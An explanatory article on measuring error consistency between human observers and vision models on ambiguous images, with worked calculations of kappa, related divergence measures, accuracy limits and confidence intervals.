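# Error consistency between humans and vision models on ambiguous images

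## Ambiguous images and the comparison of individual answers

Vision researchers use error consistency to test whether two observers make mistakes on the same images more often than expected from their accuracies alone. An observer can be a person or a computer model, as long as it gives one answer to each image. Most of the evidence comes from ambiguous images, which support more than one reasonable answer, because people and good models make so few mistakes on easy photographs that there is little to compare.

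Suppose two observers each sort 100 photographs into categories such as dog, chair and truck, and each gets 75 right. If one fails on photographs 1 to 25 and the other on photographs 26 to 50, they have no errors in common. If both fail on photographs 1 to 25, they have every error in common. Their accuracy is 75% in either case, because accuracy counts right answers without recording which images they came from.

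That matters to anyone who wants to know how an observer arrives at its answers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, the paper that introduced error consistency for comparing people with vision models, point out that two systems can reach similar accuracy by very different strategies. If the strategies were the same, the two systems should stumble over the same pictures. (The inference runs one way only, since different strategies can also end in the same errors.)

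Counting the images on which two observers are both right or both wrong doesn't solve the problem, because some of those matches occur by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will still match on 90.5% of images. At 75% accuracy the figure is 62.5%, so the imaginary pair with no errors in common, who match on only 50 of 100 photographs, agree less often than expected by chance. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), corrects for this expected agreement. A κ of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and a κ of 1 means the patterns of error are identical.

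### Molecular psychophysics

The practice of examining answers one at a time comes from research on hearing. In 1964 the psychologist David Green published a paper on how consistently people judge whether they have heard a faint sound. He divided psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, into a "molar" kind concerned with averages and a "molecular" kind concerned with single stimuli. As Geirhos and colleagues summarise his argument, psychophysics should aim to predict a person's response to an individual stimulus, rather than an average over many trials or, worse, over many people. (A trial is one presentation of one stimulus to one observer, together with the answer.) Green also predicted that accuracy would stop being a good way to judge models of perception once they became advanced enough. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) traces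 error consistency back to the same idea.

People do not repeat their own answers exactly, which limits how well such prediction can work. In a typical detection experiment, someone who goes through the same 100 trials twice gives the same response on only about 75 of them, so even a perfect model of that person would miss some answers. Researchers therefore do not expect a model to reach a κ of 1 with people. They compare its κ with the average κ between pairs of people, called the human ceiling.

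Berg (1992), in *A profile analysis model*, defined molecular psychophysics as a trial-by-trial analysis of the relationship between the stimulus and the listener's response. Oberfeld, Stahn and Kuta (2014) used this kind of analysis in *Why Do Forward Maskers Affect Auditory Intensity Discrimination?* They asked seven listeners which of two short tones was louder. In some conditions an irrelevant loud tone came a tenth of a second before each of the two, and the listeners became much worse at the task. Perhaps the irrelevant tones made the listeners' impression of the target tones noisier, or perhaps their loudness biased the judgement in a particular direction. Either would lower accuracy, so accuracy alone could not distinguish between them. The experimenters therefore varied the loudness of every tone at random from trial to trial and checked how the answers changed with it. For most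 listeners and conditions, the answers depended on the loudness of the irrelevant tones, while the noise rose only slightly.

Error consistency is much cruder than that. It records only whether each answer was right or wrong, and compares this with another observer's result on the same image. This crudeness allows the same calculation to work for a person and for a neural network. Unlike Green's question, however, error consistency requires somebody to know the right answer.

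### Four kinds of ambiguous image

Degraded photographs are the most common kind of ambiguous image. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) applied twelve manipulations to ordinary photographs. Some are mild, such as removing colour. Others, such as blurring, adding noise and reducing contrast from 100% to 1%, are applied in steps, from levels that leave the object easy to recognise to levels that make recognition practically impossible. Line drawings and silhouettes also belong in this category because they remove information. Experimenters make line drawings by running an edge detector over a photograph, and silhouettes by filling the object's outline with black.

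A cue-conflict image shows a whole object, but its shape and texture suggest different answers. Experimenters use neural style transfer to give a picture of one object the surface texture of another, for example giving a cat the skin of an elephant.

Other images lie between categories. People can disagree about a sharp photograph if it shows a vessel a little too wide for a cup and a little too narrow for a bowl. Checking the label can't settle such a case, because there is no exact boundary between the meanings of "cup" and "bowl". Labelling mistakes, which can be corrected, are a separate problem and are also common. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2021) cites an estimate that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most vision models of the last decade, are plainly wrong.

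The last type of ambiguous image is the bistable figure, which has two complete interpretations that a viewer cannot see at the same time. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) lists four classic types: the Rubin vase, which can be seen as a vase or two faces; the Necker cube, a wire cube seen from above or below; the duck-rabbit; and the drawing that shows either a young woman or an old one. People who keep looking tend to switch between the two interpretations.

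For measurement, these images differ in where the correct answer comes from. The label of a degraded photograph comes from the original, so a photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog" however much noise covers it, even if viewers can no longer recognize it. For cue-conflict images, experimenters by convention count the category of the shape as correct, so a person who answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin has made an error, even though the elephant skin is really there. In both cases the label is fixed before anyone answers, which is all the calculation of κ requires.

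An image between categories often has no correct label, only the answer that most people gave. If 60 people in 100 say "cup" and 40 say "bowl", a researcher can treat "cup" as correct and calculate error consistency, but "error" then means disagreement with the majority, and two observers who share errors may simply share a minority opinion. Researchers can't do this for a bistable figure such as the duck-rabbit, because seeing the rabbit instead of the duck is not a mistake. They have to look at how often observers choose each interpretation.

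### The standard experiment

Much of the evidence on degraded and cue-conflict images comes from one experimental design developed by researchers in Tübingen. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) gives the timing. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to hold the participant's gaze. The image then appears for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise for another 200. The participant then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories. Five are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and the other six are everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard).

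The short display and the mask are meant to make the comparison with models fairer. In the brain, signals pass forward from the eye through a series of visual areas, and also back from later areas to earlier ones. The networks in the 2018 study had only forward connections. People can recognise an object in an ordinary photograph in under 200 milliseconds, which is too little time for much feedback, and Geirhos and colleagues chose a mask that reduces the influence of feedback as much as a non-invasive experiment can. The human scores therefore measure how well people recognise objects at a glance, and people who could look for longer might do better.

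ImageNet sorts its photographs into 1,000 classes, including over a hundred dog breeds that hardly anyone can name. People naturally say "dog", so the experimenters grouped 227 of the classes under 16 everyday words, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. A model still produces a probability for each of its fine-grained classes. The experimenters average the probabilities within each of the 16 groups and take the group with the highest average as the model's answer. The 2018 study added the probabilities instead, which favours "dog" because that group contains so many breeds. The experimenters could also have retrained the last layer of each model to give 16 answers. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* rejects this option in its appendix because retraining involves many choices that could bias the result, and in one small network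 the last layer holds more than half of all the parameters.

Comparing individual answers also requires several people to see the same image. The 2018 study showed different images to different participants, so its data can be used for averages but not for error consistency. For the 2021 paper, Geirhos and colleagues therefore reran all twelve of those experiments with the same images for everyone and added five more datasets: sketches, line drawings made by edge detection, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The resulting benchmark, model-vs-human, contains 17 datasets, 85,120 trials from 90 observers, and results for 52 models. All 17 datasets consist of out-of-distribution images, meaning images of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data of standard models.

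The ninety observers were spread over seventeen datasets, with four in each of the twelve degradation experiments and between five and ten in each of the other five datasets. Four people make only six pairs, so the human ceiling on the degradation datasets rests on very few individuals. The researchers deliberately tested a few people on many trials in a darkened room, with a calibrated screen and a fixed viewing distance, rather than many volunteers on their own laptops. Everyone did 320 practice trials first. Participants were told to guess when unsure, so a human error in these data may be a confident mistake or a guess.

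The benchmark score excludes the easiest condition of each graded experiment, because an undistorted photograph doesn't test robustness. It also excludes every condition in which people's average accuracy is below 20% (guessing among 16 categories would give 6.25%). When people can't make out the object, their pattern of errors is mostly luck, so there is no point in testing whether a model reproduces it.

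The design is still in use. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) takes its human data from the same benchmark and compares each model with each person separately before averaging. But in *LAION-C* (2025), a set of harder distortions for models trained on huge collections of web images, each participant saw different images, so each image has exactly one human answer. This allows a model to be compared with people, but not two people with each other on the same image.

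### The models

Convolutional networks, the standard design for most of the 2010s, pass small filters across the whole image and combine the results over many layers, from edges up to objects. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other from the start. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with text, and models of its type classify an image by finding which of several written labels fits it best. Other models feed the image into a large language model, which answers in text. Both these and CLIP-type models count as vision-language models.

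The 2021 benchmark tested 52 models, none of which answered in text. Of these, 24 were ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Among the rest, 8 were trained without labels, 5 were trained on images altered to fool them, 5 were vision transformers, 9 were conventional designs trained on far more images, and one was CLIP.

Models that answer in text need extra care because they don't have a fixed list of categories. Panagopoulou and colleagues gave the model two candidate labels and calculated which one it rated as more probable. Another option is to use whatever the model writes, but its answers can then change between runs. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six such models three times each on 300 images in a path-following task and calculated κ between runs of the same model. It ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. The failures were therefore largely systematic,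 but variation between runs still adds noise to any comparison with people based on a single run.

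## How error consistency is calculated, and what replaces it when no answer is correct

To calculate κ, a researcher first marks each observer's answer for each image as correct or incorrect. The observers can see the images in different orders, since the researcher can sort the answers afterwards. The rest of the calculation uses only these marks, so it is the same for 16 categories as for 1,000.

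Suppose a person and a model both classify 160 images, as in the line-drawing and silhouette experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed. The person gets 120 right (75%) and the model 88 (55%). People and ImageNet-trained networks scored about this well on the silhouettes. Both are right on 76 images, only the person is right on 44, only the model is right on 12, and both are wrong on 28.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
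|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 44 | 120 |
| Person wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 88 | 72 | 160 |

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of images on which the two are both right or both wrong. Here it is (76 + 28) / 160 = 0.65.

The expected agreement, c_exp, is the share of matches that two observers with these accuracies would reach by chance, if the errors of one had no connection with the errors of the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, both observers are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). So:

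c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525

κ is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = (0.65 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) ≈ 0.26

Chance would produce 84 matches on the 160 images, and this pair has 104. That is 20 more than chance, out of a possible 76 more, so κ is again 20/76, or 0.26. κ can also be negative. It is −0.33 for two observers who are each 75% accurate and have no errors in common.

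Jacob Cohen published the formula in 1960, long before it was used on vision models, as a measure of how well two raters agree when they sort the same items into categories. Error consistency applies it to whether each answer was right or wrong, rather than to the labels themselves. The name is slightly imprecise, because shared successes count as well as shared errors. Geirhos and colleagues defend the name by arguing that people and good networks are right most of the time, so their few errors provide most of the information about how they work.

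### κ as a measure of shared difficulty

Rewriting the formula makes it clearer what a high κ means. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model is right on image i and 0 if it is wrong, and let hᵢ be the same for the person. The expression mᵢhᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)(1 − hᵢ) is then 1 if the two match on that image and 0 if they don't. It multiplies out to 1 − mᵢ − hᵢ + 2mᵢhᵢ. Averaging over all the images gives

c_obs = 1 − m̄ − h̄ + 2 × (average of mᵢhᵢ)

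where m̄ and h̄ are the two accuracies. The expected agreement multiplies out in the same way:

c_exp = 1 − m̄ − h̄ + 2m̄h̄

When we subtract the second line from the first, most of the terms cancel. What remains is twice the difference between the average of the products and the product of the averages, and that difference is the covariance of the two records. The appendix of *More Accurate, Less Human* therefore writes κ as

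κ = 2 Cov(m, h) / (1 − c_exp)

In the example, both observers are right on 76 of the 160 images, a proportion of 0.475, compared with 0.4125 expected by chance. The difference, 0.0625, is the covariance, and doubling it gives the 0.125 in the numerator above.

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so κ is positive when the model tends to be right on the same images as the person. With several people, hᵢ can be the fraction who were right on image i, which measures how easy the image is for people. A high κ then means the model has trouble with the same images as people.

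A highly accurate model can still differ from people in which images it gets right. In the silhouette test of *More Accurate, Less Human*, SigLIP (a CLIP-type model) and Claude Opus 4.6 were both more accurate than the human observers. But the correlation between the model's results and the fraction of people who were right on each image was 0.53 for SigLIP and 0.81 for Claude.

The claim in the same appendix that accuracy and κ can vary independently is slightly too strong. In the example, the person is right on 32 more images than the model, so on at least 32 images one is right and the other wrong, and their κ can't reach 1. Geirhos and colleagues say more carefully that κ corrects for accuracy but is not independent of it.

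κ and an ordinary correlation coefficient divide the same covariance by different quantities. The two measures are equal when the two accuracies are equal. Otherwise κ is closer to zero (0.26 against 0.29 in the example), because it counts a gap in accuracy as disagreement and a correlation doesn't.

### From pairs to a benchmark score

To give each model a single score on the model-vs-human benchmark, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* calculates κ separately for every person and every condition, where a condition is one level of one distortion, such as 5% contrast. It then averages over the conditions, over the people and finally over the 17 datasets. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* describes the same calculation but averages over the people first. The order makes no difference as long as everyone in a dataset has answered every condition.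 Each dataset counts equally, so the 160 line drawings influence the final score as much as the 1,280 cue-conflict images.

Calculating κ once over all the images in a dataset would inflate the score. For example, suppose two observers are each right on 90% of 100 slightly blurred images and 30% of 100 heavily blurred ones. If their errors within each set are independent, κ is 0 for both sets. In the combined set, each observer is 60% accurate, so the expected agreement is 0.52. The observed agreement is 0.70, which gives a κ of about 0.38, but only because both observers do worse on the heavily blurred images.

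Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how much they resemble the brain and its behaviour, also divides a model's κ for each condition by the κ between people in that condition. A model with a κ of 0.10 gets 0.25 if the κ between people is 0.40, while a model with a κ of 0.05 gets 0.50 if the κ between people is 0.10. This puts all conditions on a common scale but magnifies small differences in conditions where people agree little with each other.

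A model can be compared with people one at a time or with their average. Geirhos and colleagues calculated κ between the model and each person and took the mean. *More Accurate, Less Human* calculates κ once, using the fraction of ten people who were right on each image. An average may be easier to match than ten noisy individuals, which could make models look too good next to a human ceiling calculated from pairs of people.

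Comparing a model with the fraction of people who were right gives nearly the same result as comparing it with each person and averaging. The observed agreement is identical under both methods. If six people out of ten were right on an image, a model that is also right scores 0.6 for agreement on that image either way. Only the correction for chance can differ, because it depends on each person's accuracy, which ranged from 59% to 84%. Across 45 models, the two methods never differed by more than 0.013.

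The human ceiling on these silhouettes was also stable. It was 0.489 as an average over pairs of people and 0.487 when *More Accurate, Less Human* compared each person with the average of the other nine. Those averages hide a lot of variation, though: the κ of individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. (A majority vote would be a different kind of target, because it discards the minority's answers altogether.)

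### Comparing the wrong answers

κ leaves out what the observers actually answered. If a photograph shows a cat, and one observer calls it a dog while the other calls it a car, both are wrong and the image counts as a match. In the 160-image example, κ would be 0.26 whether the person and the model gave the same wrong answer on all 28 of their shared errors or on none of them.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, argue that this throws away the best evidence. They compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who fail the same question may simply have met a hard question, but two students who keep choosing the same wrong option probably share a misunderstanding. (They add that the question may also be ambiguous, which is a live possibility with images too.)

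Their misclassification agreement uses only the images that both observers got wrong. The observed part is the share of those images on which the two gave the same wrong answer. The expected part depends on how often each observer used each category within this set. If one says "dog" on a fraction a of the shared errors and the other on a fraction b, they will both say "dog" by chance on a × b of them, and the sum over all categories is the expected agreement. The rest is the kappa formula again:

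misclassification agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose the person and the model give the same wrong answer on 14 of their 28 shared errors, so the observed part is 0.5. If each spreads its wrong answers evenly over 14 categories, the expected part is 0.07 and the score is 0.46. If each says "dog" on half of these images and divides the other half evenly among seven other categories, the expected part rises to 0.29 and the score falls to 0.30. The score is lower because two observers who both answer "dog" when unsure will often agree even if they saw nothing similar in the image.

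The correction is incomplete because it doesn't account for the true category. Almost anyone who misreads a truck is more likely to say "car" than "clock", so two observers can score above zero because they confuse the same categories, even if their answers to individual trucks are otherwise unrelated.

Xu and colleagues calculated both measures for pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs on 14 datasets from model-vs-human, and found many pairs that were high on one and low on the other. High κ with low misclassification agreement occurred mostly on badly degraded images, where both observers had low accuracy. The opposite pattern occurred mostly where accuracy was high, which leaves few shared errors from which to calculate misclassification agreement. Two observers with 95% accuracy and independent errors would share, on average, fewer than one error in 160 images.

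In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people had an exceptionally high κ at very low contrast but little misclassification agreement. They could make out the same objects, but they guessed differently when they couldn't. Pairs had similarly high κ under mild noise and mild blur, but they gave the same wrong answer much more often under noise than under blur.

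Both measures require the two observers to have seen the same images. Class-level error divergence, from the same two papers, doesn't. For each true category, the researcher works out how an observer's errors are distributed: of all the cats this observer got wrong, what share did it call "dog", what share "bear", and what share each of the others? The Jensen-Shannon divergence then measures how far apart the distributions of two observers are. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, it is

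JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D(P‖M) is the sum, over all answers, of P × log₂(P/M). The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Class-level error divergence is the weighted average of these values over all the true categories, and a category's weight is its share of the errors that the two observers made between them. (The 2024 paper used raw error counts as weights, so its totals grew with the number of errors.) Xu and colleagues also add half an error to every possible confusion before they start, so that a category with only two or three errors doesn't produce an extreme value.

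The calculation needs only a table of how often an observer confused each category with each of the others, so it works on old published data even if nobody kept the individual answers. It can also compare people's errors on blurred images with their errors on noisy ones. However, it does not compare answers trial by trial, so two observers who call the same proportion of cats "dog" get a good score even if they never do so on the same image.

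The choice of measure can change which model looks more human. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared four vision transformers and a convolutional network, ResNet, with people on cue-conflict images. The transformers were closer to people by κ, and also by the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of errors over the 16 true categories. But ResNet was closer when the comparison distinguished all 240 possible confusions (16 categories, each with 15 wrong answers), and this finer measure had no correlation with κ across models. Knowing that a model errs on the same cue-conflict images as people therefore gives little idea of whether it gives the same wrong answers.

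### Images without a correct answer

The calculation so far requires a correct label, which an image halfway between a cup and a bowl doesn't have. The obvious solution is to compare the answers themselves, as Cohen originally did with κ. The observed agreement is the share of images on which two observers give the same answer. For the expected agreement, we multiply the frequencies with which the two observers use each category and add up the products. If one observer says "cup" on 60 of 100 such images and the other on 50, both say "bowl" on the rest, and they give the same answer on 70, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 and κ is 0.4.

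This version would be a poor replacement for error consistency on ordinary photographs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that Cohen's κ on answers distinguishes between different mistakes but doesn't adjust for accuracy. Suppose a set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and two observers are each right on 90% of the cats and 90% of the dogs, with independent errors. Error consistency is 0, as it should be, but κ on the answers is 0.64 because both observers are usually right. This objection doesn't apply when no answer is correct, because there is no accuracy to adjust for.

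Goel and colleagues' measure uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options instead of its single answer. They do this because comparing only top choices counts two models that put 51% and 49% on the first option as disagreeing, although their probabilities are nearly identical, and counts models at 99% and 51% as agreeing. Their measure needs no labels for the observed agreement but does need them for the expected agreement, so it can't handle an image that has no correct answer.

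κ on answers has a more serious limit, which shows up with a single bistable figure. Suppose people say "duck" in 70% of trials with the duck-rabbit, and a model says "duck" every time. Model and people give the same answer in 70% of trials. The expected agreement is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0, which is also 0.70, and κ is 0. A model that always says "rabbit" gets 0 as well, because both figures are then 0.30. An observer that never changes its answer has no covariance with anyone. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* proves the equivalent result for records of right and wrong: if exactly one of two observers is always right, κ is 0 whatever the other does.

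A model that varied its answers wouldn't necessarily score higher. If it said "duck" at random in 70% of trials, it would match the human proportions, but its κ would still be about 0 because observed and expected agreement would both be about 0.58. κ measures whether two observers' answers change together from one image to the next, and in repeated trials of the same image, the image doesn't change.

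One simple alternative is to count how often a model gives the most common human answer. *More Accurate, Less Human* uses this measure alongside κ. Its advantage is that a model can't raise its score by being right where people are typically wrong. But it ignores minority answers, so a 51–49 split counts the same as a unanimous vote. On the duck-rabbit, the model that always says "duck" would score 100%, while the model that matches the human proportions would score about 70%.

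To keep the minority in view, researchers compare whole distributions of answers. The first thing they usually want to know is how divided people are, and for this they use entropy. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, define it for each image as

H = −(1 / log K) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose category i and K is the number of categories on offer. H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes are spread evenly over all the categories. The division by log K matters when comparing studies. A 60–40 split between "cup" and "bowl" has an entropy of 0.97 if those were the only two options, but only 0.24 if people could choose among 16.

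The same formula works for the probabilities a model assigns to the categories. Singh and Pakrashi correlate the two entropies across images to see whether models are uncertain where people are divided. But entropy doesn't show which answers people gave. A group that says "duck" 70% of the time and "rabbit" 30% has the same entropy, 0.88, as a group with the proportions reversed.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is sensitive to the difference. Singh and Pakrashi use an equivalent form, the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate distributions, to measure how much several models disagree with each other. It works equally well for comparing a model with a group of people. The three models have the following divergences from people who say "duck" in 70% of trials.

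| Model's answers | κ on answers | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|
| "Duck" in 70% of trials, at random | about 0 | 0 |
| Always "duck" | 0 | 0.17 |
| Always "rabbit" | 0 | 0.49 |

A researcher can obtain a model's distribution directly from its output probabilities, without running the model hundreds of times. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, asked vision-language models to list every animal in the duck-rabbit, began the answer for them with "I see a", and recorded the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some of the probability for the duck went to "bird", so researchers using this method must decide which words count as which interpretation.

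Human votes are harder to interpret than a model's probabilities. With only ten votes per image, chance alone will usually produce some divergence, even from a model that has the proportions exactly right. A 70% vote for "duck" can also mean either that seven people in ten always see the duck or that each person sees it in seven trials out of ten. The divergence from a model's probabilities is the same in both cases.

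## How unequal accuracy and small samples change the score

For images with a correct answer, the usual measure is κ. A value such as 0.26 is hard to interpret because the range of possible values depends on how accurate the two observers are, and because a few hundred images are rarely enough to measure κ precisely.

### Limits set by accuracy

If both observers get every image right, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so the formula for κ divides zero by zero. κ is then undefined, which is reasonable because there are no errors to compare. If only one observer is perfect, κ is always 0, as it is for a model that labels every image "duck".

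Close to these extremes, a single answer can greatly change κ. If two observers each miss one image out of 160, and it is the same image, κ is 1. If one of them had got that image right, κ would be 0.

Unequal accuracy also puts a cap on κ, which is why the pair in the 160-image example can't reach 1. Geirhos and colleagues give the general rule, which is that observed agreement can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. With accuracies of 75% and 55%, that is 0.80, so

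maximum κ = (0.80 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) ≈ 0.58

The highest κ this pair could reach is therefore 0.58, and it scored 0.26. κ also has a lower limit, because agreement can't fall below |p₁ + p₂ − 1|. In the example that is 0.30, which gives a minimum κ of −0.47. κ can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal, and −1 only if both are 50%.

The limits plotted in the 2020 paper are looser because they depend on the expected agreement instead of the two accuracies. An expected agreement of 0.525 could also come from two observers who are each about 61% accurate, and their κ could reach 1. A pair that looks far from the plotted limit may therefore be close to the highest κ its two accuracies allow.

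The cap on κ can be very low. In the cue-conflict experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people gave the shape answer on about 78% of images, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so on 18%. With this gap in accuracy, κ can't exceed about 0.12, so the network could not have come near the 0.331 measured between pairs of people, whichever images it got wrong. Its measured κ with people was 0.068. The network does differ from people here, because it mostly answers with the texture, but that was already clear from its accuracy.

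People's accuracies are usually closer to each other than to a model's. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* points out that we should therefore expect pairs of people to score higher on model-vs-human than pairs of a person and a model, even before looking at which images they got wrong. Leaving out the conditions with large accuracy gaps wouldn't solve the problem, because the remaining conditions would differ from model to model and the final scores wouldn't be comparable.

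### The copying model

To separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of shared errors, the same paper uses a copying model. The second observer copies the first one's response with probability p_copy and otherwise answers independently, with its own accuracy. For error consistency, the "response" is only whether the answer is right or wrong. No network really works like this, but the copying model gives κ a concrete meaning.

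The paper's first proposition is that if the two observers are equally accurate, κ = p_copy. The two always match on copied trials and match at the chance rate on all the others, so

c_obs = p_copy + (1 − p_copy) × c_exp

and putting this into the formula for κ leaves p_copy. A κ of 0.4 between two equally accurate observers means that they agree as often as if one had copied 40% of the other's results.

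The second proposition covers unequal accuracies, where κ is p_copy multiplied by a mismatch factor f:

κ = p_copy × f, with f = (1 − Σ P₁(y)²) / (1 − Σ P₁(y)P₂(y))

P₁(y) is how often the first observer, whose responses the second one copies, gives response y, and P₂(y) is the same for the second. With only two possible marks, this simplifies to

f = 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − c_exp)

In the example, with the person as the first observer, f is 0.375 / 0.475, or about 0.79. Dividing κ by f gives a p_copy of exactly 1/3.

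We can check this against the original counts. A model that copies a third of the person's results must be right on 45% of the remaining images to reach 55% overall. Of the 120 images the person got right, the model copies 40 and gets 36 of the other 80 right, for a total of 76. Of the 40 images the person got wrong, it gets 12 right. These totals match the table we used to calculate κ.

We can also find p_copy without imagining any copying, by subtracting the model's accuracy on the images the person got wrong from its accuracy on the images the person got right. The model was right on 63% of the images that the person got right (76 of 120) and on 30% of those that the person got wrong (12 of 40), so p_copy is 33 percentage points.

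κ is the same whichever observer comes first, but p_copy isn't. If the person copies the model, p_copy in the example is 0.25 instead of 0.33, so researchers who report it have to say which observer they treated as the reference. The model also has no way to produce a negative κ, since a probability can't be below 0.

If the reference observer is right exactly half the time, the mismatch factor f is 1 and κ equals p_copy. This is because the numerator of f is 0.5, and the expected agreement is also 0.5 whatever the other observer's accuracy, just as a coin flip matches any prediction half the time. The following table shows κ for models that all copy one third of people's results.

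| Model accuracy | κ if people are 50% accurate | κ if people are 75% accurate | κ if people are 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 55% | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

For this reason, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* strongly recommends experiments in which people get half the images right. That makes κ easier to interpret, but a very accurate model's score is still capped at a low value. If people are right on 50% of images and a model on 90%, the model must be right on at least 80% of the images that people get wrong. Its accuracy on the images that people get right can be at most 20 points higher, so neither p_copy nor κ can exceed 0.20.

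The paper ends with different practical advice, which is to aim for an accuracy of about 75% and never more than 90%. Psychophysicists often choose images of roughly this difficulty, because participants lose motivation if they fail too often, and very high accuracy leaves few errors to study. The paper doesn't reconcile the two recommendations. An accuracy of 75% seems a sensible compromise, since κ still depends on the model's accuracy, but much less than when people are 90% accurate. Researchers who follow this advice can also divide κ by f and report p_copy next to it.

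### Confidence intervals and the number of images

A different set of 160 images would have given a different κ, yet many papers report κ as a single number. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty from the data they already have by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the original one.

We can estimate the uncertainty in κ by resampling the 160 images. We draw an image at random, record whether the person and the model were each right about it, and put it back, repeating this until we have 160 entries. Some images will appear two or three times and others not at all. We calculate κ from these entries, then repeat the whole procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of these κ values form the confidence interval, which in the example runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.40.

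A significance test checks only whether two unrelated observers could have produced this κ by chance. The observed accuracies of 75% and 55% are only estimates, so each simulation first draws a plausible true accuracy for each observer from a beta distribution, which becomes narrower as the number of images grows. It then generates independent results for 160 images and calculates κ. The p-value is the share of simulations in which κ is at least as far from 0, in either direction, as the measured value.

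The p-value in the example is below 0.001, so we can be confident that the person and the model share more errors than chance would produce, although we don't know whether κ is nearer 0.15 or 0.35. In model-vs-human, the same test gave a significant result for most comparisons between CLIP and individual people. The exceptions were comparisons with κ close to 0.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues simulated 88 million experiments with independent observers to work out how far κ strays from 0 by chance. They also warned that the confidence interval in Cohen's original paper is wrong, though people still use it. Their simulation shows whether a κ of 0.26 is above chance, but not how precise that estimate is.

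The copying model can also help researchers plan experiments. Before collecting data, they can choose two accuracies and a target κ, calculate the matching p_copy, and simulate results for any number of images. Repeating the simulation many times shows how much κ would vary. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* found that with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval still spans about 0.2 at 400 trials, which is roughly the size of the gap between people and models on model-vs-human.

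Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many images. For two observers with 75% accuracy and a κ of 0.5, the standard large-sample formula gives a width of about 0.31 at 160 images, 0.20 at 400 and 0.12 at 1,000. The paper recommends at least 1,000 trials per observer as a balance between precision and what is practical in an experiment with people. The line-drawing and silhouette experiments each had 160 trials per observer.

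High accuracy makes the problem worse. At 95% accuracy and 400 images, the same formula gives an interval about twice as wide, because each observer makes only about 20 errors. Bootstrapped values are also too low on average when errors are rare. An observer who made two errors on 50 images will have none in about 13% of the resamples, and κ is then 0, or undefined if the other observer has none either. Very low accuracy has the same effect, because κ is also 0 between an observer with no correct answers and one with some.

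These intervals account for uncertainty about the images but not about the people. *More Accurate, Less Human* resamples images and keeps its ten human observers fixed, and the procedure in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* also resamples trials. A different group of people might have given a different result on the same images. This is a concern for the degradation experiments in model-vs-human, which had only four participants each.

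### Two benchmarks reanalysed

The model-vs-human score is an average over people, conditions and datasets, so a confidence interval for one pair doesn't show how reliable the average is. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* therefore draws 10,000 resamples, recalculates the whole score for each, and takes the confidence interval from those scores.

The main finding of the 2021 paper still holds: people are clearly more consistent with each other than with any of the models. The ranking of the models is much less certain, because each model's interval overlaps with those of its neighbours. Intervals for single distortions can be even wider, for example on images with scrambled phase. Averaging over 17 datasets removes much of this noise, but not enough to separate models with similar scores.

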